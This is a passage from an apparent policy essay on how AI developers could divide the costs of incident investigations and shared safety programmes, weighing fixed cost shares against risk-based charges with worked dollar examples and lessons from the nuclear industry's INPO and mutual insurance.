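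AI developers might face this situation after criminals use several companies' models in an attack. The companies could split the cost of one investigation equally and settle compensation later. The most useful evidence would be each company's records of what its models had done, but a company would be reluctant to hand over records that it expected to increase its share of the compensation. The agreement should therefore require every company to preserve and provide the relevant records before anyone has seen them. A court or arbitrator could divide the compensation, so the investigator would not have to decide how much each company owed for its mistakes.

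### The case for charging by risk

A serious argument for linking costs to findings is that, with a fixed key, careful companies subsidise careless ones. In the $300 million example, the third developer has the lowest risk score but pays $75 million under the fixed key, compared with $60 million if shares followed scores. The first developer, which poses the greatest risk, pays $30 million less than it would if shares followed scores.

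A charge based on risk also gives each company a reason to improve. If the first developer spent $10 million on better safeguards and reduced its score from 50 to 40, its share would fall by about $17 million. Under the fixed key its share would not change, though it might still improve its safeguards to avoid an accident or reassure customers.

Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill was considering a body like INPO, which might evaluate drilling projects and share the results with insurers and government regulators. An insurer that knew which rigs were dangerous could charge more to insure them or refuse to cover them.

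#### What the nuclear record can prove

American reactors became safer and more reliable after INPO began its work. According to World Nuclear News, automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to an average of zero, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its former level. Reactors' output also rose from about 63 percent of the maximum possible to about 91 percent.

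These large improvements are weak evidence for risk-based premiums, because the industry's overall record doesn't show how much the premiums contributed. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and chief executives did not want to explain a bad grade in front of their peers. A reactor also earns more when it shuts down less often, and the extra income was probably worth more to its owner than an insurance discount.

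Equal liability may also have encouraged safety. Devanney argues that Price-Anderson made nuclear companies insurers of one another, and that they set up INPO after Three Mile Island made them realise this. If he is right, the prospect of paying for another company's accident is enough to make companies care about each other's safety, even without individual risk charges. But the industry had other reasons to worry about its weakest member, including public opposition and stricter regulation.

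His argument could apply more strongly to AI, where a few developers would each owe a large part of the bill. If five developers split a $5 billion payment equally, each would owe $1 billion. They would probably want to know a good deal about one another's safeguards, but they would also have a strong reason not to join.

#### When a lower score does not mean less risk

A company benefits from a lower risk score whether or not its models have become safer. If better safeguards cost $10 million and consultants could talk the assessor into the same reduction for $1 million, a developer would save $9 million by hiring the consultants instead. Linking costs to findings therefore works best where improving safety is easier than appearing to improve it.

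Nuclear evaluation comes closer to meeting that condition than AI evaluation does. INPO has decades of experience with similar plants, and its inspectors can watch people at work. AI tests are much less settled, and Singapore and South Korea got different results when they ran the same one. If developers were charged $1 million for each percentage point of failed runs, the developer of one agent would owe about $42 million based on Singapore's results and $65 million based on South Korea's, and would dispute the test software.

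A charge can also discourage developers from looking for problems. If the charge rises with the number of serious incidents a developer reports, a developer with poor monitoring pays less because it notices fewer of them.

#### Shares and prices

When three developers divide a fixed total in proportion to their risk scores, each can lower its payment only by reducing its risk relative to the others. If all three halved their risk, to scores of 25, 15 and 10, they would still pay $150 million, $90 million and $60 million, unless they agreed that they now needed a smaller programme.

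They could instead pay a set price of $3 million for each point. With scores of 50, 30 and 20, this would raise the same $300 million. If all three halved their scores, each would pay half as much. If only the first developer cut its score to 40, it would save $30 million and the other two would pay no more, so they would have less reason to fight the reduction. However, the programme would be $30 million short, and the first developer would have an even stronger reason to press the assessor for a lower score.

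A mutual insurer can handle such a shortfall better than three developers sharing a bill, because it holds reserves and can adjust everyone's premiums gradually. It can also consider several kinds of evidence, as NEIL does, so that no single finding determines the price. This is still mostly hypothetical for AI, because there are few past losses to calculate premiums from.

Until the tests are more reliable, a common fund could base small discounts on conduct that an outsider can easily check. It might reduce a developer's contribution by 5 percent for preserving agents' transcripts for a year, and by another 5 percent for reporting serious incidents within three days. A developer would keep the discount even if the transcripts revealed something alarming, so it would save money by keeping the evidence an assessor needs.
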